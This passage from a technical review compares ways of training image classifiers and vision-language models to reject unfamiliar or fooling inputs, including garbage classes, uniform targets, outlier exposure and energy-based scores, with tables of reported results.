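The closest modern repetition is by Gupta and colleagues in 2025, who retrained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 with a 1,001st class of 10,000 fooling images. They used three kinds of search: CPPN evolution, direct evolution of pixels, and their own SPOOF search, which changes one colour value at a time on a black canvas. They then repeated the search against each retrained network. The table gives the median confidence in the target class across the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

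| Network | Search | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.6% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.6% | 99.99% |

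New searches still succeeded in eight of the nine cases. The exception was ResNet-50 under direct evolution, and even there the search fooled the network for 35% of the classes, down from 96%. Retraining didn't stop SPOOF, but the increases in the SPOOF rows don't show that it made the networks easier to fool, because the search had 150,000 trials per class after retraining and only 50,000 before.

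AlexNet's median on CPPN images fell to 11.7% in Nguyen and colleagues' earlier experiment, but only to 84.0% in Gupta and colleagues', which used a similar search and slightly more negative examples. The most likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The last layer can reweight features the network already computes, but it can't create new ones. If a fooling image and a real photograph produce nearly the same features, no choice of weights in that layer will separate them. Nguyen and colleagues trained all the layers, so their network could learn features specific to CPPN images.

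The newer results are therefore good evidence against retraining only some layers, but weaker evidence against retraining all of them. Full retraining also failed on MNIST, however, so it isn't sufficient either.

*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020) tried something similar with less extreme images. It trained a generator network to distort CIFAR-10 photographs until a classifier changed its label. The results look clearly wrong to a person but keep some of the original colours and shapes. Before retraining, between 68.5% and 78.4% of the generated images fooled the classifier, depending on the stage of the generator's training.

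When Ding and colleagues retrained the network on the distorted images with their original labels, or with ten new classes to match the ten real ones, it got only about 25% of held-out distorted images right. With a single garbage class, it got about 95% right. But in a renewed attack, the network failed to classify between 27.3% and 58.1% of the images as garbage. According to the paper, generators from different stages of training produce different distributions of images, so learning to recognise one set gives limited protection against another. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 92.4% to 88.1%.

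These percentages probably overstate the failure, because Ding and colleagues counted any label other than garbage as a success for the attack, including the label of the original photograph. If a distorted photograph of a ship still looks somewhat like a ship, labeling it a ship is only a minor mistake.

### Tests that reuse old images

Some encouraging results for the garbage class come from tests that didn't search for new fooling images after retraining. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, trained networks to classify digits, with a garbage class of noise, mixed digits and shuffled digits. The test images were real digits with small changes that altered an ordinary network's answer. The best retrained networks almost never classified these images as the wrong digit, and put most of them in the garbage class.

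But Roos calculated the changes from the ordinary network, making each just large enough to mislead that network. The retrained networks have different boundaries between classes, and a search using their own gradients might find other changes that mislead them. Roos notes that stronger ways of creating such images still need testing.

Images evolved to fool one network can fail to fool another, even if the second has no defence against them. Nguyen and colleagues trained two digit networks without negative examples, differing only in their random starting weights. Only 46% of the images evolved against one network got the same label from the other. A test on old images would therefore need at least a second ordinary network for comparison to measure what negative training adds.

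Combining several networks doesn't solve the problem either. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of three ImageNet networks and evolved images against the average, the median confidence reached 65.2% after 4,000 generations.

### Retraining CLIP while the search continues

In the experiments so far, the fooling images stayed fixed while the network trained. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, kept updating them. Their target was CLIP, and they looked for single images that match many texts at once. If s(x, c) is the similarity between image x and text c, the search maximises the worst match in a chosen set of texts:

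$$\max_x \; \min_{c \in C} \; s(x, c).$$

Raising the minimum prevents the search from settling on an image that fits a few of the texts very well and the rest badly. For 25 ImageNet classes, one image found by gradient descent scored higher than 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. A slower search that used only CLIP's scores found one that scored higher than 97.92%. Someone could add such an image to a picture library, and it could appear at the top of the results for many unrelated searches.

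As a defence, Freiberger and colleagues gave CLIP a special text label for meaningless images and trained it further on ImageNet. Every training batch included one image of random noise and one fooling image, both with this label. After each training step, the slower search updated the fooling image by one step, so the image kept adapting to the changing network.

After this training, the noise and the original fooling image scored well below the average real photograph. Freiberger and colleagues then started a new search from scratch against the retrained network. The image it found scored about as high as the average real photograph on every targeted class, and the paper concludes that the training hadn't suppressed this new image at all.

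One likely weakness is that all the fooling images came from a single continuing search. Each was a small modification of the previous one, so the network may have seen thousands of variations on one pattern but few different patterns. The training was also light, with one pass through the data and a very low learning rate. The result doesn't rule out better versions of the method. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, added a small number of outliers, altered to fool the network, to a training method that creates new worst-case examples as it goes. This increased robustness even to attacks that started from outlier datasets they had left out of training. (A later section covers this kind of training.)

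Freiberger and colleagues had more success with a defence that uses no negative examples. CLIP represents images and texts as lists of numbers, and the two groups occupy separate regions, which leaves room for images that match texts better than any real photograph does. The team moved the two groups closer together by a fixed amount. The old fooling images then beat only 1% to 3% of real photographs. New searches against the adjusted model still found images that beat between 39% and 63%, so the change only reduced the problem.

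They also trained a separate network to detect fooling images before they reach CLIP. Its training set had 60,000 images, half of them real photographs and half the same photographs altered by a search to fool a smaller version of CLIP. It correctly classified 99.01% of held-out images of the same two kinds. The detector is a useful filter against attackers who don't know about it, but the altered test images were made to fool only CLIP. The paper reports no search for images that fool both CLIP and the detector, which an attacker who knew about the filter would try to find.

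## Training the network to be undecided about outliers

A developer can train the network to give outliers equal probabilities for all K real classes (the uniform target) instead of adding a garbage class. A digit reader should then give every digit 10% when it receives static. One drawback is that the output doesn't show why the network is undecided. A badly smudged digit and a patch of static can both get 10% for every digit.

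The training loss has two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{real}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\right]$$

The first average is the ordinary cross-entropy on real images. The second, weighted by λ, is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on negative examples. It is smallest when all the class probabilities are equal, and with ten classes that minimum is ln 10, or about 2.30. It grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, so a confident answer on a negative example gives a high loss.

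To find the gradient, write each log-probability as the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The loss on one negative example is then

$$\ell = \log\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

The derivative of the first part with respect to z_k is p_k, and the second part contributes −1/K, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}.$$

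Training lowers the logit of any class with more than an equal share of the probability and raises the rest. The table shows one training step of size 1 on the earlier example, in which static produces a logit of 6 for the digit 3.

| Output | Logit before | Probability before | Derivative | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 3 | 6 | 97.8% | 0.878 | 5.12 |
| Each other digit | 0 | 0.2% | −0.098 | 0.10 |

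Confidence falls from 97.8% to 94.4%, and the loss falls from 5.42 to 4.58. Further steps bring the ten logits closer together until they are all equal.

The derivatives always add up to zero, so a step applied directly to the logits leaves their average unchanged, at 0.6 in this example. The loss depends only on the differences between the logits, so ten logits of 5 give the same loss as ten logits of −20. Two of the methods below also control the logits' overall level.

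### Generated outliers

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) used this target in what they call the confidence loss. They write the second term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It equals the cross-entropy above minus the constant ln K, so the two have the same gradients.

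Their main concern was where to get the negative examples, since nobody can sample every kind of outlier. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they trained a network on two clusters of points, one per class, plus 100 negative examples. When they drew the negative examples from a square 100 units wide, the network was still confident in empty areas near the clusters. With a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters and undecided everywhere else in the larger square.

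For images, Lee and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce negative examples close to the real data. A GAN has two parts. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image is a real training image. Normally the generator trains only to raise D(x), which makes its images resemble the training data. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for images on which the classifier is confident:

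$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\left[\log(1 - D(x)) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(x))\right]$$

where 𝒰 is the uniform distribution and β is a weight. The first term pulls the images towards the real data, and the second pulls them away from regions where the classifier is sure of a class. The generator should therefore settle on the edge of the data. The classifier trains towards the uniform target on these images, and the networks take turns to update.

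The table gives AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained in four ways. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Test outliers | No negative examples | House numbers, garbage class | House numbers, uniform target | Generated outliers, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 46.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 66.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6% | 5.2% | 31.8% | 72.0% |
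| LSUN | 40.7% | 5.6% | 34.8% | 75.1% |

Training on house numbers taught the network to detect house numbers and made it worse at detecting other photographs. The garbage class did worst, which Lee and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the negative examples. With the datasets the other way round, so that house numbers were the real data and CIFAR-10 photographs the negative examples, the uniform target gave an AUROC of at least 99.9% on every test set. (A later section covers which negative examples work best.)

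Lee and colleagues' results for generated outliers are probably too favourable, because they used 1,000 images from each test source to choose the training settings. Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee's code with its default settings and tested one network on all the outliers. On CIFAR-10, the generated outliers raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6% and worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%.

### Shorter features for unknown images

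In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) distinguish "known unknowns," the negative examples available for training, from "unknown unknowns," which appear only when the network is in use. A garbage class works on unknown unknowns only if they produce features similar to those of the known unknowns. Dhamija and colleagues wanted a training target that didn't require the network to put every unfamiliar image in a single, separate region of feature space.

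Their entropic open-set loss is the uniform target with λ equal to 1. They then looked at its effect on the feature vector F(x), the list of numbers that the last layer turns into logits. If that layer has no constant terms, each logit is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot F(x),$$

where w_k is the list of weights for class k. Halving the length of F(x) halves every logit and so every gap. In the ten-class example, this would reduce a gap of 6 to a gap of 3, and confidence from 98% to 69%. At length zero, all the logits are zero and the output is exactly uniform.

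A vector of length zero isn't the only solution. A long vector at right angles to all the weight vectors also gives equal logits, but a small change to it could upset the balance. Dhamija and colleagues therefore added a penalty on length, which gives the objectosphere loss. For an image with entropic open-set loss J_E, it is

$$J_R = J_E + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert, 0)^2 & \text{for a real image} \\ \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{for a negative example.} \end{cases}$$

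The loss penalizes real images if their vectors are shorter than a chosen length ξ, and negative examples if their vectors are longer than zero. This also determines the overall level of the logits on negative examples, which the uniform target does not specify.

Most of the shortening happened without the length penalty. In a digit reader with ordinary training, the average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unknown test images. The uniform target alone reduced the averages to 50.1 for digits and 1.5 for unknown images. With the length penalty added, they were 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for unknown images.

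Dhamija and colleagues compared these losses with a garbage class trained on the same negative examples. The negative examples were handwritten letters for the digit reader and half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The other half of the CIFAR-100 categories served as a test set. The table shows the share of real images that the network labelled correctly and accepted, at a threshold where it accepted 1% of the test outliers.

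| Real classes | Test outliers | Ordinary training | Garbage class | Uniform target | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Letters in printed fonts | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |

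On Devanagari characters, the uniform target does far better than the garbage class. But this digit reader reduces each image to only two features so that its responses can be plotted, and the garbage class has to fit in the same plane as the ten digits. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 1,024 features, the two methods do about equally well on the held-out half of CIFAR-100. On house numbers, the uniform target alone does worse than no negative training.

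Dhamija and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results by multiplying the length-trained network's confidence by the length of its feature vector. This raised the last two rows to 54.5% and 43.3%. They don't report this score for the other networks, so part of the gain may come from the score rather than the training.

### Outlier exposure

Generated images and small sets of related classes both cover few kinds of outlier. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a large and varied collection of images instead. To train the CIFAR classifiers, the team took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures from the web, and removed every image that also appears in CIFAR.

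Hendrycks and colleagues took a classifier that had finished its ordinary training and trained it for ten more epochs, or passes through the real data, with auxiliary outliers in each batch. They used the uniform target and set λ to 0.5. They chose this value using a separate set of artificial outliers, such as photographs with shuffled tiles or inverted colours, so the test outliers had no influence on training or tuning.

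The table gives averages over the eight or nine test sets for each classifier. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| Real classes | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
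| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Outliers are the positive group here, so FPR95 is the share of genuine images rejected. The extra training raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took longer but lowered the error rate to 4.26% and FPR95 to 6.15%.

Outlier exposure is much less useful for near outliers than the averages suggest. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 fell from 47.6% to 0.5% on one kind of random noise, but only from 43.5% to 28.0% on CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, it fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For the Places365 classifier, FPR95 on photographs of 69 kinds of scene not among its classes was 87.3% before the training and 87.5% after. The auxiliary outliers for that classifier came from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, so the network may have learned to tell objects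 from scenes without learning much about unfamiliar scenes.

Confidence uses only the largest probability. Hendrycks and colleagues also scored images by how far the whole output was from uniform, using the same cross-entropy as in training. This score worked better for networks trained this way, reducing FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

Outlier exposure also brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy. The test used equal numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs and outliers, and any label for an outlier counted as a mistake. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy (the root mean square) was 19.4 percentage points without outlier exposure and 9.3 with it. Both networks already had a standard correction for overconfidence.

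The method also works on text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on newsgroup posts and on questions, using Wikipedia sentences as the auxiliary outliers. At a threshold that caught 90% of outliers, the classifiers rejected 4.9% of genuine posts, down from 42.4%, and 0.8% of genuine questions, down from 43.5%.

All of these test outliers came from fixed sources. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't search for images that would raise the retrained network's confidence, so their results don't show how it would respond to such images. A network that does well on noise may still fail on them, since a search still fooled Hein and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 network.

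### Energy-based fine-tuning

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the same kind of auxiliary outliers to train the overall level of the logits. They define an image's energy as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k},$$

which is low if at least one logit is high. To ordinary cross-entropy they add, with a weight of 0.1, the average of max(0, E(x) + 23)² over real images and the average of max(0, −5 − E(x))² over outliers. These are the margins for CIFAR-10. They push real images below an energy of −23 and outliers above −5. When an outlier's energy is too low, training lowers its logits in proportion to their probabilities, as it does with a garbage class. However, the network doesn't have to become undecided. Logits of −20 for one class and −26 for nine others give an energy of about 20, well above the margin, while confidence is still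 98%. The detector must therefore use energy instead of confidence.

With in-distribution images as the positive group, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 51.0% for an ordinary network's confidence, 8.5% after outlier exposure and 3.3% after energy-based fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 80.4%, 58.1% and 47.6%. More than half of the CIFAR-100 improvement over outlier exposure comes from one of the six test sets, house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. On the other five, it fell by between 4 and 7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, so some of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

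### Language models that read images

Language models that answer questions about images can write that an image is blank or missing, since they don't have to choose from a fixed list of classes. But they often describe the image anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, the rate for most models was 90% to 100%.

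Such instructions can leave a model little room to object. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gives an example in which a question about a missing image listed four things that might be visible and required a single phrase as the answer. GPT-5 chose a person's arm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall.

Blank and unrelated images cause the same problem. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, on medical images, documents and other pictures. A quarter of the images matched the question, and the rest were black, from another subject area, or from the same area but showing something else. The models answered when they should have declined in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases, or 76% to 100% of the cases where the image didn't match the question.

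Noise may be harder for a model to reject than a missing image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced every chest X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 840 times with the noise and 1,599 times with the cat. With no image, it declined every question about whether a finding was present. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, kept all of its correct answers with either replacement, so it evidently didn't need the X-rays to get them. A reference system that relied on the image alone reported the finding in question 76.6% of the times it was shown the noise, much as a digit classifier may label static as a digit.

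In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace these answers to the training data. Every training question comes with the right image, so the loss never penalises an answer about a wrong or blank one. A model that ignores images also has a low loss if the answer is easy to guess from the question. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" 95% of the time. A model that gives "no" a probability of 95% without looking at the image has an average loss of about 0.20, so reading the images perfectly could lower the loss by only that much.

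Their remedy pairs each training question with four images: its own, a blank one, a wrong one from the same subject area, and a wrong one from another area. The target for the last three is a sentence declining to answer. This is closer to a garbage class than to the uniform target, since the model learns a specific response to bad images. In a separate first stage, the part that passes image features to the language model learns to pick the right image for a question from five candidates.

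To find out which examples matter, Ahmed and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different subsets of the examples. The table shows how often the model answered as if the image supported the question when it didn't, and how often it failed to answer when the image did support it.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same area | Wrong, other area | False refusals |
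|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Further training on right images alone made the problem worse, probably because it taught the model to answer every question. Adding blank images solved the problem for blank images but left it almost unchanged for wrong ones. Similarly, training a classifier on noise taught it about noise but not about unfamiliar animals. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right images didn't help much either. It still answered for 77.3% of the blank and wrong images.

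In the main test, Ahmed and colleagues applied both stages to ten models, some more than once with different random seeds. The models answered for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Another language model judged the responses. A comparison with human labels showed that it counted too many answers as failures, so the true rates are probably lower. On a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%.

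The drawback was more refusals on valid images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four training runs that differed only in random seed, with a range of 3.5% to 25.0%. A separate filter that checks whether the image fits the question can be just as good at stopping bad answers. In one comparison, a filter and a trained model both let through 6.0%, but the trained model answered 45.4% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% with the filter.

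These tests used blank images and genuine pictures. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the trained models on images found by searching for inputs that produce confident answers, so the low rates apply to mix-ups and failed uploads, not to deliberate attacks.

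## What the extra class and the undecided target each learn

A network learns to recognise outliers when it is trained with a garbage class, and to be unsure about them when it is trained with a uniform target. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that both methods depend on the same two quantities: the probability that an image comes from the real data rather than the negative examples, and the probability of each class, assuming that it does. The methods combine these quantities differently, so they can rank two images differently by how likely each is to be an outlier.

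### The probability that an image is in-distribution

Suppose that training images come from two sources. Write p(x|i) for the density of image x in the in-distribution source, which measures how common images very like x are there, and p(x|o) for its density among the outliers. If a share p(i) of the training images are in-distribution and a share p(o) are outliers, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(i|x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{p(o)}{p(i)} \cdot \dfrac{p(x|o)}{p(x|i)}}.$$

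With equal shares, p(i|x) depends only on the ratio of the densities. If images like x are four times as common among the outliers, p(i|x) is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

This probability depends on the outliers that the developer chose. For a classifier of animal photographs, a picture of a lamp probably has a p(i|x) close to 1 if the outliers are static, since static almost never looks like a photograph. If the outliers are pictures of household objects, the same lamp has a p(i|x) close to 0. With uniform noise as the outlier source, ranking images by p(i|x) is the same as ranking them by p(x|i), and where both densities are zero the formula gives no answer at all. (A later section covers such inputs.)

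### The output of an ideal network

An ideal network, with unlimited flexibility and training data, gives each image the output with the lowest average loss. Imagine that image x turns up many times in training with different targets, and that the average target for class k is t_k. If the network's output for class k is q_k, the average cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_k t_k \log q_k.$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class k is q_k − t_k, where q_k is the classifier's output probability for that class and t_k is the average target. Training therefore stops changing the logits only when the output equals the average target.

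With a garbage class, a share p(i|x) of the copies of x have a real label, and the rest have the label "garbage." Among the copies with a real label, a share p(y|x,i) have the label y. The ideal output is therefore

$$q_y = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i), \qquad q_{\text{garbage}} = 1 - p(i|x).$$

With a uniform target, the copies that come from the outliers have a target of 1/K for every real class. The ideal output becomes

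$$q_y = p(i|x)\,p(y|x,i) + \frac{1 - p(i|x)}{K}.$$

This is the garbage-class output with the garbage probability shared out equally among the real classes. (The result assumes that the weight λ on the outlier term equals p(o)/p(i), so λ = 1 corresponds to equal shares.)

Energy-based fine-tuning turns out to teach the first quantity alone. Under its loss, the ideal energy lies between the two margins, at a point that depends on p(i|x). With the CIFAR-10 margins of −23 and −5, it is

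$$E(x) = -5 - 18\,p(i|x).$$

An image that could only be an outlier gets an energy of −5, and one that could only be real gets −23. The class probabilities are still p(y|x,i), as in an ordinary classifier.

### Three scores

Bitterwolf and colleagues define three scores, each of which should be higher for in-distribution images:

$$s_1 = p(i|x)$$

$$s_2 = p(i|x)\,\max_y p(y|x,i)$$

$$s_3 = p(i|x)\,\max_y p(y|x,i) + \frac{1 - p(i|x)}{K}$$

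For a network with a garbage class, s₁ is one minus the garbage probability, and s₂ is the confidence, or the largest probability for a real class. For a network with a uniform target, s₃ is the confidence. A developer can also compute s₃ for a garbage-class network by adding 1/K of the garbage probability to its confidence, and so can compare the scores without retraining.

The table applies all three to three invented images, with ten classes.

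| Image | p(i\|x) | Top class probability | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

B looks more in-distribution than A under s₁ because its p(i|x) is higher, but A looks more in-distribution under s₂ and s₃ because its class is much clearer. C looks more in-distribution than A under s₂ but less so under s₃, which gives more weight to the class probabilities.

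If the outliers the classifier meets in use come from the same source as the training outliers, s₁ gives the best possible ranking, and adding class probabilities can only make it worse. But an unfamiliar image usually comes from somewhere else, so p(i|x) is based on a comparison between the real data and the wrong outliers. The class probabilities can then help. Image B, for example, might be an unlisted animal photographed in the same style as the listed ones. Its style keeps p(i|x) from falling very low, but the classifier splits its probability between cat and dog, so s₂ and s₃ are low.

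The second clue helps only if unfamiliar images tend to have unclear classes. A fooling image comes from a search for an image with a clear class, so it may look more like A. On such an image, s₂ and s₃ are likely to do worse than s₁.

The uniform target can also make a valid but ambiguous input indistinguishable from an outlier, as Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate with one-euro coins. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country. Suppose a classifier is trained to name the country, with poker chips as outliers. Its ideal output for the common side gives every country the same probability. The uniform target trains it to give the same output for a chip, so its confidence can't distinguish the two. A garbage class avoids this problem because its ideal probability is near zero for either side of a coin and near one for a chip. Even s₂ separates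 them, since with 20 countries it is 5% for the common side and close to zero for the chip.

### Both targets with the same training

Real networks only approximate these ideals, so Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same network design with each target, using the same schedule and outliers. The outliers were nearly nine million web photographs from the OpenImages collection, shrunk to the size of CIFAR images. FPR95 in the table is the share of outliers accepted. The mean covers seven sets of test outliers for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

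| Real data | Training and score | Mean | House numbers | Other CIFAR set | Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, confidence | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform target, s₃ | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Garbage class, s₁ | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Garbage class, s₂ | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary, confidence | 67.6% | 75.5% | 80.6% | 77.4% |
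| CIFAR-100 | Uniform target, s₃ | 35.0% | 47.4% | 84.6% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Garbage class, s₁ | 31.1% | 11.6% | 93.9% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Garbage class, s₂ | 33.3% | 37.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% |

Both targets have excellent mean results, but nearly all of the improvement comes from far outliers. The uniform target reduced both classifiers' error to zero or nearly zero on images of classrooms and two kinds of noise. On near outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier improved slightly, while the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted more CIFAR-10 images after either kind of training than before.

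The garbage probability did worst on near outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the real data, s₁ accepted 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images, while random guessing would accept 95%. The theory predicts this, because the garbage class learned to separate CIFAR photographs from OpenImages photographs, and both CIFAR sets came from the same larger collection. A CIFAR-10 image therefore looks in-distribution to s₁, even if it shows an object outside the CIFAR-100 classes. Scoring the same network by s₂ lowered the acceptance rate to 84.5%, about the same as with the uniform target.

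The choice of score mattered about as much as the choice of target. The pattern held across five training runs on CIFAR-10, with a mean of 15.5% for the uniform target, 19.2% for the garbage class with s₁ and 16.0% for the garbage class with s₂. The difference between 15.5% and 16.0% is too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Across five combinations of real data and outliers, including one based on ImageNet, the uniform target averaged 19.5% and the garbage class averaged between 19.3% and 19.6%, depending on the score.

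Changing the outliers made a much bigger difference. When Tiny Images replaced OpenImages as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 26.1% of CIFAR-100 images after training with the uniform target, and 24.1% to 24.8% with the garbage class. An ordinary classifier accepted 62.9%.

The clearest evidence that s₁ can be risky comes from training on narrow outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as the only outliers. The classifier with a garbage class learned to reject house numbers perfectly, but its average AUROC on other outliers was 83.6% with s₁ and 89.6% with s₂, compared with 88.4% for the uniform target. On uniform noise, its AUROC was 58.3% with s₁ and 91.1% with s₂. Lee and colleagues had found the garbage class much worse than the uniform target with the same kind of outliers, but in this repetition it did slightly better once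 its score included the class probabilities.

One network can also estimate the two quantities without a shared softmax, using K ordinary class outputs and a separate yes-or-no output for p(i|x). With s₃, this design had a mean FPR95 of 16.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for two separate networks, one for each task, so sharing features between the tasks helps. The confidence of the class outputs alone gave 29.3%, well below the ordinary network's 53.0%, even though the loss never trained those outputs on outliers.

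### Conflicting comparisons

Two earlier papers reached opposite conclusions about these targets. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that classifiers with a reject class were "not as competitive" as outlier detectors with ordinary class outputs, even after outlier exposure. They gave no figures for the reject class and didn't describe how they trained it or which score they used.

*An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* found the reverse. Thulasidasan and colleagues added a garbage class, trained it on 100,000 Tiny Images, and used its probability as the score, which is equivalent to s₁. In their results, FPR95 is the share of genuine images rejected.

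| Real data | Test outliers | Uniform target | Garbage class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 scenes | 17.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 scenes | 49.8% | 23.4% |

Some of these gaps are large, but the comparison isn't controlled. Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the figures for the uniform target from the original paper on outlier exposure, where the networks were trained on outliers only in the final ten epochs. Training with outliers from the start worked better in that paper. The garbage-class networks appear to have been trained on outliers throughout, so part of their advantage may come from longer exposure.

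The test images probably favoured the garbage class too. Thulasidasan and colleagues didn't test the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images or the CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images, which is where s₁ did worst in the controlled experiment. In that experiment, s₁ did best on house numbers, where it also beat the uniform target.

The weight on the outlier loss seems a less likely explanation. The original paper on outlier exposure used a weight of 0.5, and with a garbage class there is no separate weight to tune. When Bitterwolf and colleagues varied the weight for the uniform target on CIFAR-100, the mean FPR95 was 36.4% at 0.5 and 35.0% at 1. It was much worse only at much smaller weights, reaching 52.4% at 0.1.

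Results on text are also evidence against a general advantage for the garbage class. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that the garbage class beat the uniform target on all five test sets for a classifier of newsgroup posts. For a classifier of short film reviews, the results were mixed. Replacing the uniform target with the garbage class lowered FPR95 from 32.6% to 0.7% when the outliers were reviews from another film site, but raised it from 33.0% to 70.9% when they were descriptions of pictures.

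In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both targets on a standard benchmark and found no consistent winner either. They compared them by the share of outliers accepted, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did.

| Real data | Test outliers | Uniform target | Extra class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.8% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.7% | 30.5% |
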